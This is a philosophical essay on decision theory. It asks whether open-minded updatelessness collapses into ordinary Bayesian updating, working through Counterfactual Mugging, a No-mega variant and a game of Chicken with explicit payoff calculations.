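# Does open-minded updatelessness collapse into ordinary updating?

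## Updateless agents and hypotheses they never considered

In decision theory, an updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it observed anything, even when later observations make that plan look bad. Sometimes such an agent thinks of a possibility that its planning left out. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, proposed that the agent should then rebuild its initial probabilities to include the new possibility and follow whichever plan those probabilities favour. This may seem to be just ordinary learning from evidence. That would be a problem, because an updateless agent deliberately refuses to let evidence re-rank its plans and expects to gain something by refusing. A puzzle about a coin toss shows what it expects to gain.

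### Paying Omega

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) imagines a being called Omega that never lies and can predict what people would do. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would hand over the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and your answer has no other consequences.

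An agent's prior is the set of probabilities by which it ranks policies before taking any observation into account. Here the prior gives heads and tails one half each. A policy is a complete plan that says what to do after each possible observation. Only two policies are worth comparing, paying if asked and refusing if asked, and the agent compares them by expected utility: the average of what a policy yields, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Counting utility in dollars, paying is worth

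0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Refusing is worth $0, because Omega foresees the refusal and keeps the prize on heads as well.

An orthodox reasoner does one more thing before deciding, which is to take in the news that the coin landed tails. The usual rule for this is conditioning. After observing E, the agent replaces its probability for each hypothesis, P(H), by P(H given E), which Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, define in the standard way as P(H and E) divided by P(E). Conditioning rules out every possibility incompatible with what the agent has observed. Heads is incompatible with tails, so its probability falls to 0, the probability of tails rises to 1, and paying is now worth

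0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100.

The agent that has conditioned sees a loss of $100 with no compensation anywhere, and it keeps its money.

Both calculations are correct, but they use different probabilities, and the dispute is over which probabilities should govern the choice. Nesov pointed out that someone who had known of the deal in advance could have signed a contract with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $1,000 if they failed to pay Omega, and would have been glad to sign it. But the agent in his story first hears of the game after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign such a contract, so it will pay only if its own way of making decisions leads it to.

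An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, even after observations arrive. It therefore pays Omega the $100, because under that prior the policy of paying is worth $4,950. The idea goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which describes a decision algorithm that performs no explicit Bayesian updating. A Bayesian would set the probability of the heads world to zero and rescale the rest, whereas Dai's algorithm keeps every possible world at its original weight and computes what a given answer would bring about in each. It can ignore worlds where its answer makes no difference, without removing them from its beliefs.

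An updateless agent still uses its observations to determine which branch of its policy to carry out. Dai illustrated this with an urn of five red and five white balls. An algorithm must predict the color of each ball drawn and earns a score for accuracy. The best policy, chosen before the first draw, is to announce the share of red balls among those still in the urn. The algorithm therefore announces 0.5 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An agent that conditioned on each draw would make the same predictions. In the mugging, the two methods lead to different actions because the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in the other.

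The same dependence explains why an updateless agent chooses a whole policy at once rather than a separate act for each observation. *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that compares whole policies always gets $20, while one that chooses each act separately may take $10 if it expects that it would also have taken $10 had the coin landed the other way.

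According to the same entry, the two most common rivals, causal and evidential decision theory, both recommend the act that is best given the agent's current beliefs. (They differ over whether to judge an act by what it causes or by what one should expect given that one performs it.) In their usual forms, both therefore refuse to pay Omega, though both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough, which for the causal theory means before Omega makes its prediction. Updatelessness is meant to remove this mismatch between what an agent would agree to beforehand and what it does when the time comes.

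### Unlikely and unthought-of

The figure of $4,950 assumes that the agent is certain of the rules of Omega's game and uncertain only about the coin. Suppose that, long before the meeting, the agent had given some small probability q to ever meeting a being like Omega. The policy of paying would then have been worth q × $4,950. A smaller q makes the policy less valuable, but paying is still better than refusing as long as q is above zero.

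Now suppose the agent had never considered such a game. It had no value for q, not even a small one. Its prior did not rank paying above or below refusing, because neither policy was among those it ranked.

Philosophers call this second condition unawareness. An agent's awareness state is the set of propositions it has conceived of, whatever credence (degree of belief) it gives them. This set includes hypotheses the agent has considered and dismissed, even those it gives a credence of zero, but not hypotheses it has never thought of. Awareness growth occurs when the agent conceives of a proposition outside this set.

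Steele and Stefánsson's book *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) opens with a conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and wonders whether to release a moth that may eat it. She gives a credence of 0.9 to the moth's eating the cactus and 0.1 to its leaving the cactus alone, and she weighs up the release accordingly. It does not occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest in its own right. That scenario does not sit in her calculation with a very low weight. Her two credences already add up to 1, and the calculation has no term for it. (The story has a real model in Australia in the 1920s, where the moth did wipe out the cactus. Other imported pest controls there turned out worse.)

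They count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or doing more thinking. By this standard, the early industrialists were unaware of global warming because they lacked the science. Ordinary oversights also count as unawareness, as when a tenant comparing renting with buying worries about a rent increase but forgets that the landlord might sell the flat.

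Conditioning can raise an agent's credence in an unlikely hypothesis, but it cannot do so for a hypothesis the agent has never considered, because there is no prior credence to raise. Suppose an agent has a credence of one in a thousand in a hypothesis, then observes something a thousand times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Conditioning raises the credence to about one half. Steele and Stefánsson accordingly treat conditioning as the rule for learning that a proposition one had already entertained is true, and awareness growth as a revision of the space of possibilities itself.

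An agent might try to account for hypotheses she hasn't considered by adding a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the specific hypotheses conceived so far is true. Philosophers disagree about how much this helps. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of "everything else", since she would need some grasp of the full range of possibilities to subtract the ones she can describe. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that the usual argument from defective catch-alls fails and that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to awareness growth. Whoever is right, an updateless agent still has a more pressing problem. Giving some credence to "something I haven't thought of" may make the conservationist more cautious, but once she thinks of the native plants, she still has to decide whether to let that thought change her plan.

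### Keeping the plan or rebuilding it

Discovering a new hypothesis poses a special problem for an updateless agent, because the agent defers to a ranking of policies made at the outset, and that ranking didn't take the hypothesis into account. Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways to respond.

A closed-mindedly updateless agent ignores the awareness growth and keeps to its original policy. This has the advantage of keeping the agent consistent over time, but Macé and colleagues think it is clearly undesirable whenever the prior omits something important. The conservationist example supports this view, since she would release her moth even while picturing it eating the native plants. Closed-mindedness can also leave an agent without guidance, as when a player discovers mid-game that a rule forbids the planned move. Macé and colleagues consider this a fairly minor defect, because the agent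 could switch to the nearest permissible policy or make an exception and be open-minded in such cases.

An open-mindedly updateless agent revises its prior when its awareness grows, then re-evaluates its plan using the revised prior. Roughly, it follows the policy it now thinks it should have adopted at the outset. The name comes from the philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn's "open-minded Bayesianism", a framework for Bayesian reasoning under unawareness. Abram Demski's 2024 "open-minded" decision theory is a different proposal.

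A reader's comment under Nesov's post describes a variant of Omega's game that illustrates the two responses. The reader invented No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. With probability p, No-mega comes out of a box. Otherwise Omega comes out and plays the usual game. Under the prior, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, since No-mega gives payers nothing, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is the better policy if p is below about 0.33.

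In the reader's version, the value of p is written on the box. In a variant without the inscription, the agent has conceived only of Omega when it opens the box. Omega steps out, reports that the coin landed tails, and asks for $100. It then occurs to the agent, for no particular reason, that a No-mega might have been in the box instead.

The closed-minded agent pays because its original prior contained only Omega's game, and paying was worth $4,950 under that prior. Thinking of No-mega later doesn't change its decision. The open-minded agent asks how probable it should have thought No-mega was before it opened the box. If the answer is 0.1, paying was worth $4,455 and refusing $1,000, so it also pays. If the answer is 0.5, paying was worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000, so it refuses.

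Omega has already stepped out of the box, so the agent knows that No-mega did not. The agent still gives No-mega a probability of 0.1 or 0.5, because it is asking what was best at the outset, when the box was shut. For the same reason, it ignores the fact that the coin landed tails. It has added the new hypothesis to its prior without updating on its observations.

### The two parts of the definition

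Macé, Clifton and Kollin favour a version of the proposal called "ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness", or EA-OMU, where "ex ante" means "as judged from the outset". The qualifier distinguishes it from a more guarded version, in which the agent returns to its old policy whenever open-mindedness would let an adversary exploit it. From here on, "open-minded updatelessness" means EA-OMU unless otherwise stated. EA-OMU places two requirements on an agent at every point where its awareness has grown.

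The first concerns the prior. The agent must adopt the probabilities that it now thinks it should have assigned at "time 0" to the hypotheses in its current awareness state. Time 0 is the standpoint from which it decided to become updateless. This revised prior uses today's list of hypotheses and today's judgement about how probable each should have been, but only the information the agent had at time 0. The result need not match anything the agent ever believed. In the box example it does not, since the agent had no opinion about No-mega before opening the box.

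Much depends on what "should have" means. Macé and colleagues deliberately leave this open, and their account takes a theory of how to set priors as an input. They mention the principle of indifference, which divides probability equally among the hypotheses on the list, as an illustration they admit is unrealistic. Under this principle, an agent that has just thought of a second type of bargaining opponent would give each type a probability of one half. More plausibly, they suggest, it would think about the processes that produce such opponents, such as evolution, and estimate how often each type arises. The choice of principle can change what the agent does. In the box example, an agent that applies indifference gives No-mega a probability of one half and keeps its $100, while an agent that considers No-mega far-fetched and gives it one tenth will pay.

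The second requirement is that the agent begin to follow the best available policy, judged by the revised prior from the standpoint of time 0. A policy is available if the actions it prescribes match what the agent has done so far. Someone who handed Omega the $100 yesterday can no longer adopt a policy of refusing, however good that policy now looks. The evaluation still includes branches of the decision problem that the agent's observations have ruled out, so it counts what a policy would have earned if the coin had landed heads.

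Both requirements concern only the agent's past. An agent that has always met them can later stop, for example because it comes to prefer binding itself to a fixed policy that other agents can predict more easily.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin wanted a way for an artificial agent to commit early in a conflict and still correct the commitment when it becomes aware of possibilities it had missed. Whoever commits first can gain an advantage over those who wait and respond, so early AI systems may come under pressure to commit before they have thought of the relevant possibilities, such as the other side having an unfamiliar idea of fairness.

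They also anticipated the suspicion that their agent is simply updating. They say that an agent revises its prior by specifying a new one over an awareness state that contains propositions it had not conceived of before, and that this is different from Bayesian conditionalization. The distinction is easy to accept for the agent with the box, because no observation prompted it to think of No-mega. But in their main example, a game of Chicken, the agent thinks of a new kind of opponent only after its actual opponent has done something it did not expect. The objection is that revising the prior in such a case lets the agent respond to the evidence after all.

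## What the objection claims

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents come under pressure to bind themselves before their rivals do. Macé and colleagues proposed open-minded updatelessness partly in response to that pressure, and Kokotajlo summarised the proposal in a 2023 comment. On his reading, it has a way to distinguish changes in credence called "updates" from those called "awareness growth". The agent works out what its credences would have been if it had made all the awareness-growth changes and none of the updates, then follows the policy those credences favour. Kokotajlo offered this summary to check his understanding, then asked what the proposal gains.

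Kokotajlo's summary is close to the definition, but he asks what the agent's probabilities would have been at the outset, whereas Macé and colleagues ask what they should have been. An agent that asks what it should have believed applies its present standards for setting priors.

The summary is useful to a critic because it describes both things as changes in credence. The critic can then ask why an agent that refuses one sort of change should welcome the other. Even a supporter's description raises the same question. Levinstein, in *All of ben_levinstein's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum comments, endorses the basic approach, on which agents do what they would have committed themselves to "given some reconstructed prior". Kokotajlo distrusted the reconstruction, partly because he doubted that evidence from observation and evidence from pure reasoning are distinct.

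### The argument in premises

Kokotajlo stated the objection informally, but it is easy to formalise, and the game of Chicken gives an example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or "dare" (drive straight on). In Macé and colleagues' version, the opponent predicts Alice's policy perfectly and moves first. Alice has decided to dare whatever happens, and she expects the opponent to foresee this and swerve. When the opponent dares instead, she considers for the first time that some opponents might be "crazy", meaning that they dare whatever her policy is. She revises her prior to include them, and she swerves if she now thinks they deserved enough probability at the outset.

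The objection runs as follows:

1. The agent meets the new hypothesis in the course of experience.
2. It therefore changes the probabilities by which it ranks policies.
3. To change those probabilities in response to experience is to update.
4. So whatever speaks against updating speaks against open-minded updatelessness.

Alice seems to fit every part of the description. She saw the opponent dare, her probabilities changed, and she gave up a plan she had meant to keep. An onlooker who didn't know her reasoning would say she had learned from what she saw.

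Experience did bring Alice the hypothesis, but Macé and colleagues build this in as an assumption. They note that she might have thought of something else, such as that the opponent really swerved and her senses deceived her. Experience plays no such part in other cases, such as that of the agent with the box, who thought of No-mega for no particular reason. Clifton recalls in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies* that the original idea allowed for two ways of revising a prior. One was becoming aware of new possibilities, which changes the prior's support (the possibilities to which it gives some probability). The other was "philosophy", or reflection on the principles for setting priors. Someone who gives up the principle of indifference after thinking about it may change her prior without observing anything relevant or conceiving of a new hypothesis.

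The objection doesn't apply to her, and it barely applies to the agent with the box. For the objection to work, "in the course of experience" has to mean that an observation prompted the thought, as it did for Alice, and not just that the thought came after the agent began to observe things. Otherwise the agent has not changed its probabilities *in response to* experience, and the argument doesn't show that it updated.

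By definition, an open-minded agent then changes its probabilities. But thinking of crazy opponents doesn't tell Alice how probable they are. She has to judge how probable they should have seemed at time 0, using her principles for setting priors. So an observation can lead her to a hypothesis whose probability she then sets by those principles. The premises above leave open whether the observation also affects that probability.

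### Two senses of "updating"

The objection's weak point is the word "update". If it covers every change that experience prompts, then Alice updates. But updateless decision theory was developed in opposition to conditioning, which is only one kind of change, and an agent can avoid conditioning while still changing its probabilities in other ways.

So the argument uses "updating" broadly when it classifies Alice and narrowly when it appeals to the case against updating. For the argument to work, the critic has to show that the reasons against conditioning are also reasons against any change in the prior that an observation prompts. There are several reasons against conditioning, and not all of them apply to every such change.

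In Omega's original game, conditioning on tails removes the $10,000 from the calculation, but adding a hypothesis does not. If the agent with the box adds No-mega with probability 0.1, the probability of meeting Omega with the coin landing heads falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The $10,000 still counts, with slightly less weight, and paying is still the better policy. One reason to reject conditioning is that it discards branches of the problem, and that reason does not apply here.

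The critic might instead appeal to consistency over time. Conditioning leads an agent to abandon a policy that it would earlier have signed a contract to keep, and open-mindedness can do the same. An agent that comes to give No-mega a probability of 0.5 will refuse to pay Omega, even though it would have signed Nesov's contract to pay before it thought of No-mega.

But these agents judge the plans they abandon differently. The agent that conditions on tails refuses to pay even though it still thinks paying was the best policy before the toss. The open-minded agent refuses because it now thinks paying was the wrong policy from the start. A rule against abandoning plans one still thinks were right would therefore forbid the first refusal and permit the second. To forbid both, the critic needs a rule against abandoning any plan. That rule is closed-mindedness, and it would require the conservationist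 to release her moth regardless.

The reason most likely to carry over is that if observations can change what an agent does, other agents can arrange for it to observe things that suit them. Kokotajlo pointed out that someone could threaten an open-minded agent that had never thought of such a threat, and that the agent might give in because its awareness had grown, even though it had not updated. This seems to me the strongest version of the objection, but it is a claim about how agents fare against one another, so the definition of "update" cannot settle it.

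### Which updating agent?

Anyone who claims that open-minded updatelessness collapses into updating must also specify which updating agent it is supposed to match. The candidates differ in whether they revise their prior when their awareness grows and whether they condition on what they have observed. In the table, P₀ is the original prior, P₁ is the revised prior, and E is everything the agent has observed. Each cell names an agent and gives the probability it uses for a hypothesis H when it ranks its options.

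| | Keeps its original prior | Revises its prior on awareness growth |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditions on observations** | Ordinary Bayesian: P₀(H given E) | Open-minded updater: P₁(H given E) |
| **Does not condition** | Closed-minded updateless agent: P₀(H) | Open-minded updateless agent: P₁(H) |

The ordinary Bayesian here is a textbook figure who conditions within a fixed set of hypotheses. (On de Canson's view, orthodox Bayesians can do more than this.)

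Suppose all four agents open the box, meet Omega, hear that the coin landed tails, and then think of No-mega. The ordinary Bayesian ignores the new thought and refuses to pay, because it has conditioned on tails. The closed-minded updateless agent also ignores the thought, but it pays, because paying is the best policy under its original prior.

The open-minded updater takes No-mega into account. If it thinks No-mega should have had a probability of 0.1, its revised prior gives 0.45 to Omega with heads, 0.45 to Omega with tails and 0.1 to No-mega. It then conditions on having met Omega and heard "tails", which raises the probability of Omega with tails to 1, so it refuses to pay. It would also refuse if it had given No-mega a prior of 0.5. The open-minded updateless agent uses the same revised prior but doesn't condition on what it has observed, so it pays if No-mega's prior is 0.1 and refuses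 if it is 0.5.

The open-minded updateless agent should be compared with the open-minded updater because the two differ only in conditioning. Both have thought of the same hypotheses and given them the same prior probabilities, so any difference in what they do must come from conditioning. A comparison with the ordinary Bayesian changes two things at once. At 0.5, for instance, the ordinary Bayesian and the open-minded updateless agent both keep their $100, but this is not a collapse because their reasons differ. The Bayesian refuses because it has ruled out heads, while the updateless agent refuses because No-mega would have rewarded refusers so well.

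Ordinary Bayesian updating is an even worse guide in Alice's case. Alice had settled on daring and was certain that her opponent would respond by swerving, so the opponent's dare had a probability of 0 under her original prior. Conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero, so she has to change her prior before she can condition on the dare.

Comparing the open-minded agent with a closed-minded one isolates the effect of awareness growth, but doesn't show whether the open-minded agent conditions on what it observes. The comparison may still explain some of the objection's appeal, because an agent that changes its mind after a surprise looks like an updater next to one that never reconsiders its plan.

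### Four meanings of "collapse"

Even with the rival fixed, "collapse" can stand for four different claims, each of which calls for its own evidence.

A critic might mean that revising the prior is the same mathematical operation as conditioning. The critic would then have to find some proposition X, already within the agent's awareness, such that conditioning the original prior on X always gives the revised prior. P₁(H) would equal P₀(H given X) for every H, including the new hypothesis. The most promising starting point is de Canson's defence of orthodox Bayesianism, which treats awareness growth as refinement, in which a hypothesis the agent already had divides into more specific ones. If Alice had allowed for "some other kind of opponent", the crazy type could be one of those kinds. But conditioning rules out possibilities and dividing a hypothesis does not, so the critic would still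 have to explain how dividing amounts to conditioning.

A different claim is that the agent's revised prior is an evidence-influenced prior, shifted by observations the agent meant to set aside. Macé and colleagues' formal treatment suggests a way to test for this. They include an agent's awareness state in its history, along with its observations and past actions, so two agents can be aware of the same hypotheses after observing different things. For example, one Alice might think of crazy opponents after seeing a dare, and another while waiting for the game to start. If they share the same principles, had the same information at time 0, and both follow the definition, they should arrive at the same prior probability for crazy opponents. If the Alice who saw the dare arrives at a higher one, and only the dare explains the difference, then evidence has influenced her prior.

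The definition explicitly allows observations to affect which hypotheses an agent considers, so the critic needs more than the fact that Alice would never have thought of crazy opponents without the dare. The critic has to show that observations also affect the probabilities the agent gives those hypotheses. Even then, the agent would not necessarily be conditioning, since a dare might make crazy opponents seem a little more plausible in retrospect without ruling anything out.

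The argument's conclusion depends most on the claim that both agents lose the benefits of not updating. Whether they do depends on which benefit is meant. Macé and colleagues name two: following the policy that was best at the outset, and being harder for others to exploit. They argue that no agent can always have both when awareness can grow.

Macé and colleagues' open-minded agent keeps the first benefit by definition, provided that one judges "best at the outset" by the revised prior. A critic could dispute that standard, or show that evidence has contaminated the prior. Macé and colleagues concede that their agent can be exploited. They call an agent exploitable if some adversary does best by making it aware of something, and if the policies it then prefers do worse against that adversary than the ones it preferred before. Both conditions are judged from the agent's new awareness state.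 But such cases don't show that the protection against exploitation is gone. The collapse would be complete only if adversaries could exploit the open-minded updateless agent as readily as they exploit the open-minded updater.

The remaining claim is that the two agents act alike in every decision problem and under every revised prior. If this were true, they would also benefit equally, because Omega and the opponent in Chicken respond only to what an agent would do. But the box gives a counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim. At 0.1, the open-minded updateless agent pays Omega and the open-minded updater refuses. No observation prompted the thought of No-mega in that case, so a critic can still make the narrower claim that the two agents act alike whenever an observation brings the new hypothesis to mind, as the dare did for Alice.

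## Cases where the verdicts agree and cases where they differ

Alice's game of Chicken is a good test of this narrower claim because she thinks of crazy opponents just when she sees the dare. Macé and colleagues gave the game payoffs, so we can calculate what each agent does next. Whether the open-minded updateless agent acts like the open-minded updater depends on how probable Alice thinks crazy opponents should have seemed at the outset.

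### The payoffs and the threshold

Alice's best outcome is 0, which she gets if she dares and her opponent swerves. She gets −1 if she swerves while the opponent dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. A normal opponent dares if it predicts that she would swerve if she saw it dare, and swerves if it predicts that she would dare anyway. A crazy opponent dares in both cases.

Macé and colleagues use "crazy" broadly, for any opponent that dares by mistake or because it wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve. The definition also fits a sane driver who committed himself to daring before looking into Alice's plans. It is therefore not absurd to suppose that one opponent in twenty, or even one in five, is crazy.

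Suppose for the moment that Alice knows about both kinds of opponent from the start and gives crazy ones a prior probability of p. She does best to dare whenever the opponent swerves, so she only has to decide what to do if it dares. If her policy is to dare even then, normal opponents swerve and cost her nothing, while crazy opponents crash into her:

U(always dare) = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p.

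If her policy is to swerve when the opponent dares, normal opponents take advantage of it by daring. Crazy opponents dare as they always do, so she ends up swerving whoever she meets:

U(swerve if the opponent dares) = (1 − p) × (−1) + p × (−1) = −1.

Swerving is the better policy when −1 is greater than −10p, or when p is above 1/10. Below 1/10, Alice does better to accept an occasional crash so that normal opponents back down. The threshold is the loss from swerving divided by the loss from crashing, so a worse crash would lower it.

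In the version with unawareness, Alice at first knows only about normal opponents. Under her original prior, always daring is worth 0 and swerving is worth −1, so she plans to dare. When the opponent dares too, she cannot condition her original model on that move, because its probability in the model was 0. She can still see from the payoffs that swerving beats crashing, but she cannot explain what kind of opponent would dare.

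Since Alice's history includes her awareness state, her policy has to cover three situations. She might see a swerve, see a dare while still knowing only about normal opponents, or see a dare with crazy opponents in mind. A normal opponent predicts her move in each. (Alice never actually sees a dare without thinking of crazy opponents, because the example assumes that the dare brings them to mind. But that is the situation she would have imagined if she had asked herself beforehand what to do about a dare.)

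This leaves two serious candidates. Alice can dare in all three situations, or she can plan to dare and then swerve once she is newly aware of crazy opponents. A normal opponent that foresees the swerve will dare in order to bring it about. The two policies are therefore worth the same as before:

U(always dare) = −10p and U(swerve once newly aware) = −1.

Only the meaning of p changes. It is now Alice's revised prior for crazy opponents, which is the probability she thinks she should have assigned to them at time 0.

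### Three agents after the dare

The table shows what three agents do after seeing the dare and thinking of crazy opponents. It leaves out the ordinary Bayesian, whose original model no longer works.

| Agent | Value of daring against value of swerving | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded updateless agent | 0 against −1, under the original prior | Dares | Dares |
| Open-minded updateless agent | −10p against −1, under the revised prior | Dares (−0.5 against −1) | Swerves (−2 against −1) |
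| Open-minded updater | −10 against −1, now that the opponent has dared | Swerves | Swerves |

The open-minded updateless agent acts like the closed-minded agent at 0.05 and like the updater at 0.2, so it doesn't always match either one. The 0.05 case is enough to refute the narrower claim, because the two open-minded agents act differently there even though an observation brought the new hypothesis to mind and both give it the same prior probability.

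At 0.05, the open-minded updateless Alice dares even though she can work out that she is about to crash. A normal opponent would have foreseen her daring and swerved, so the car coming towards her must belong to a crazy opponent. Like an updateless agent who pays Omega, she dares because her policy was the better one at the outset, although it turns out badly in the branch she is in.

Suppose a hundred Alices each play once, and five of them face crazy opponents. If they are open-minded and updateless and set p at 0.05, ninety-five of them never see a dare, because their normal opponents back down. The other five see a dare, think of the possibility of crazy opponents, dare anyway, and crash, for a total loss of 50. A hundred open-minded updaters would never crash, but each would have to swerve, because every normal opponent would know that daring works, and their total loss would be 100.

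One might suppose that the updater swerves because the dare has convinced it that its opponent is crazy, but it need not believe anything of the kind. Normal opponents dare against an updater too, since they know it will swerve. A dare is then certain from either kind of opponent and tells the updater nothing about which kind it is facing. If its revised prior for "crazy" was 0.05, its probability after conditioning is still 0.05:

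(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.05.

Conditioning also removes the possibility that the opponent swerves, and with it the only benefit of being someone who would dare. The updater then chooses between −10 and −1, so it takes −1 whatever the value of p. In Omega's game, conditioning on tails likewise removes the $10,000 prize.

When p is 0.2, both open-minded agents swerve, but they calculate differently. The updateless agent compares what each policy was worth at the outset, which is −2 for always daring and −1 for swerving. The updater compares a certain crash, worth −10, with a certain swerve, worth −1. Their decisions differ again if a crash is worth −4 instead of −10. Always daring is then worth −0.8 at the outset, so the updateless agent dares, while the updater still swerves because −4 is worse than −1.

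A critic could accept all of this and reply that p will never be as low as 0.05 once Alice has seen a car fail to swerve. How she arrives at p is a separate matter, but the reply has some force in Chicken, because her decision there depends on whether p is above or below 1/10. A case in which the size of p makes no difference would be useful.

### A mugging discovered on the spot

The following case, constructed for illustration, changes Omega's game so that the agent learns at the same time that such offers exist and that it has lost the toss. The agent has never imagined that anyone might toss a coin and reward people for what they would have done had it landed the other way. A stranger introduces itself as Omega and proves that it is honest and can predict what people would do. It explains the rules, says that the coin has landed tails, and asks for $100.

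The open-minded updateless agent treats the two pieces of news differently. Learning that such offers are possible enlarges its awareness state, so it asks what probability, q, it should have given at the outset to ever receiving one. It treats the coin landing tails as an ordinary observation and ignores it when ranking policies. As in Omega's original game, the policy of paying was worth q × $4,950 and refusing was worth nothing. If q is one in a million, paying was worth about half a cent, which is still more than nothing, so the agent hands over its $100.

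The open-minded updater accepts the same q and then conditions on everything it has heard. Because the coin landed tails, the branch with the prize is ruled out, so paying is now worth −$100 and the updater refuses. The closed-minded agent made its plan without considering such offers, so it has no clear instructions. It might apply the closest rule in its plan, perhaps the one about strangers who ask for money.

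The two open-minded agents differ here however small q is, provided that it is above zero. They also differ however large it is. Suppose a critic insists that meeting Omega must have influenced the revised prior, and that the agent now thinks it should have been certain of receiving such an offer. Then q is 1, paying was worth $4,950, and the agent still pays. The critic would have to show that the evidence had also got into the agent's prior for the coin, which was an ordinary fair coin before the toss and which the agent already knew how to think about. (Muggings that turn on a mathematical fact in place of a coin toss are harder to handle.)

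Thinking of further possibilities could change the updateless agent's mind. If it also thought of No-mega, which rewards people who would refuse, it would refuse too once it considered No-mega more than about half as likely as Omega. The two agents would then agree by coincidence, as they do in Chicken at 0.2, since the updater would be refusing because of the coin.

### What a normal opponent can gain

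The two kinds of agent therefore act differently, even when an observation prompts the new thought, but the difference may not be worth having. The numbers in Chicken show how it affects the two benefits of updatelessness, which are optimality at the outset and protection against exploitation.

Judged by the revised prior, the open-minded updateless Alice does at least as well as both rivals at every value of p. This is to be expected, since she chose her policy by that standard. Her policy is worth −10p or −1, whichever is higher, while the closed-minded agent always gets −10p and the updater always gets −1. When p is 0.05, the updater does half a point worse than Alice on average, and when p is 0.2, the closed-minded agent does one point worse.

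A more troubling problem is that a normal opponent can exploit Alice by making her think of crazy ones. Suppose her revised prior for crazy opponents is 0.2 and her actual opponent is normal. If the opponent swerves, she dares and never thinks of crazy opponents. If it dares, she thinks of them, concludes that swerving was the better policy, and swerves. The opponent can predict both outcomes, so it dares.

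This makes Alice exploitable in Macé and colleagues' sense. By her own current estimate, the policy she now prefers is worth −1 against a normal opponent, while the one she preferred before is worth 0. Of a hundred such Alices, eighty would face normal opponents, and each would lose a point that a closed-minded agent would keep. The other twenty would face crazy opponents, and each would lose 1 point where a closed-minded agent would lose 10. Compared with closed-mindedness, open-mindedness loses the group 80 points against normal opponents and saves it 180 against crazy ones.

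Updatelessness still offers Alice some protection against exploitation. When p is below 1/10, normal opponents gain nothing by daring, because the updateless Alice would think of crazy opponents and dare anyway. They can take a point from an updater whatever its p. To exploit the updateless Alice, an opponent also has to do something she hasn't yet thought of. Kokotajlo, who is otherwise sceptical, granted that an agent's reconstructed prior may be harder to influence than the probabilities it reaches by conditioning, since behaviour the agent had already allowed for would leave that prior unchanged. He wanted to see how much of the problem this would solve, but doubted that it could solve all of it.

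One reason for doubt is that the threshold depends on the payoffs. It is 1/10 only because a crash is ten times as bad as a swerve. If a crash were a thousand times as bad, Alice would swerve whenever p was above 1/1000, and at p = 0.05 she would be as easy to exploit as the updater. Someone who can choose what to threaten can therefore lower the threshold by threatening something worse. Alice's best defence would be to judge that opponents who would carry out such a damaging threat, whatever her policy, are correspondingly rare, but the structure of the game doesn't guarantee this.

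### The price of being unexploitable

Macé and colleagues call their more cautious version "unexploitable open-minded updatelessness", or UE-OMU. A UE-OMU agent accepts the same policies as the standard open-minded agent unless changing its policy would make it exploitable. In that case, it accepts only the policies that were acceptable before its awareness grew.

The guarded agent differs from a closed-minded one. The conservationist who thinks of the native plants can keep her moth in its box, because no adversary would gain from her having thought of them. In Chicken, however, the guarded Alice has to dare at every value of p. Normal opponents foresee this and swerve, so nobody exploits her.

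But she crashes whenever her opponent is crazy. When p is above 1/10, always daring scores an average of 10p − 1 points less than swerving, which is 1 point at p = 0.2 and 4 points at p = 0.5. Since normal opponents swerve when they face such an Alice, she thinks of crazy opponents only when she has met one. So when the rule tells her to ignore this new thought, she is already facing a crazy opponent rather than the normal one the rule was meant to deter.

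Macé and colleagues conclude that the guarded version puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation, and they prefer the version that is optimal at the outset. Within this game, the arithmetic supports them, because the expected value of swerving already includes every point Alice loses to normal opponents, and above 1/10 swerving is still the better policy. Someone who prefers the guarded version must be considering something the payoffs leave out, such as a reputation that will matter in later games.

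If there is such a consideration, an open-minded agent can take it into account without adopting a rule against being exploited. Macé and colleagues mention two reasons, besides being easier to predict, why the agent might make itself closed-minded. Open-mindedness might require too much computation, or the agent might expect that staying open-minded would lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't currently endorse.

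In a later comment, Clifton wrote that if an agent knows of strong enough specific reasons why staying open-minded would do harm, such as other agents who would punish it, open-minded updatelessness itself recommends that the agent bind itself to a fixed policy. If the agent knows of no such reason, Clifton thinks it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good. This distinction helps an agent that can foresee a particular kind of manipulation, but it is much less help to Alice, who had no idea that there was anything for an opponent to make her think of.

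### What does the proposal gain?

Kokotajlo pressed this point in a 2023 exchange about the proposal. Suppose that every agent acts on the policy its reconstructed prior favours, and that its prior changes whenever another agent does something it hadn't thought of. Then each agent has a reason to commit to some outlandish strategy, so that the others will add the strategy to their priors and conclude that they should have planned to accommodate it. Kokotajlo saw this as the commitment races problem again, with agents racing to influence one another's awareness, so he asked what an agent gains by not updating.

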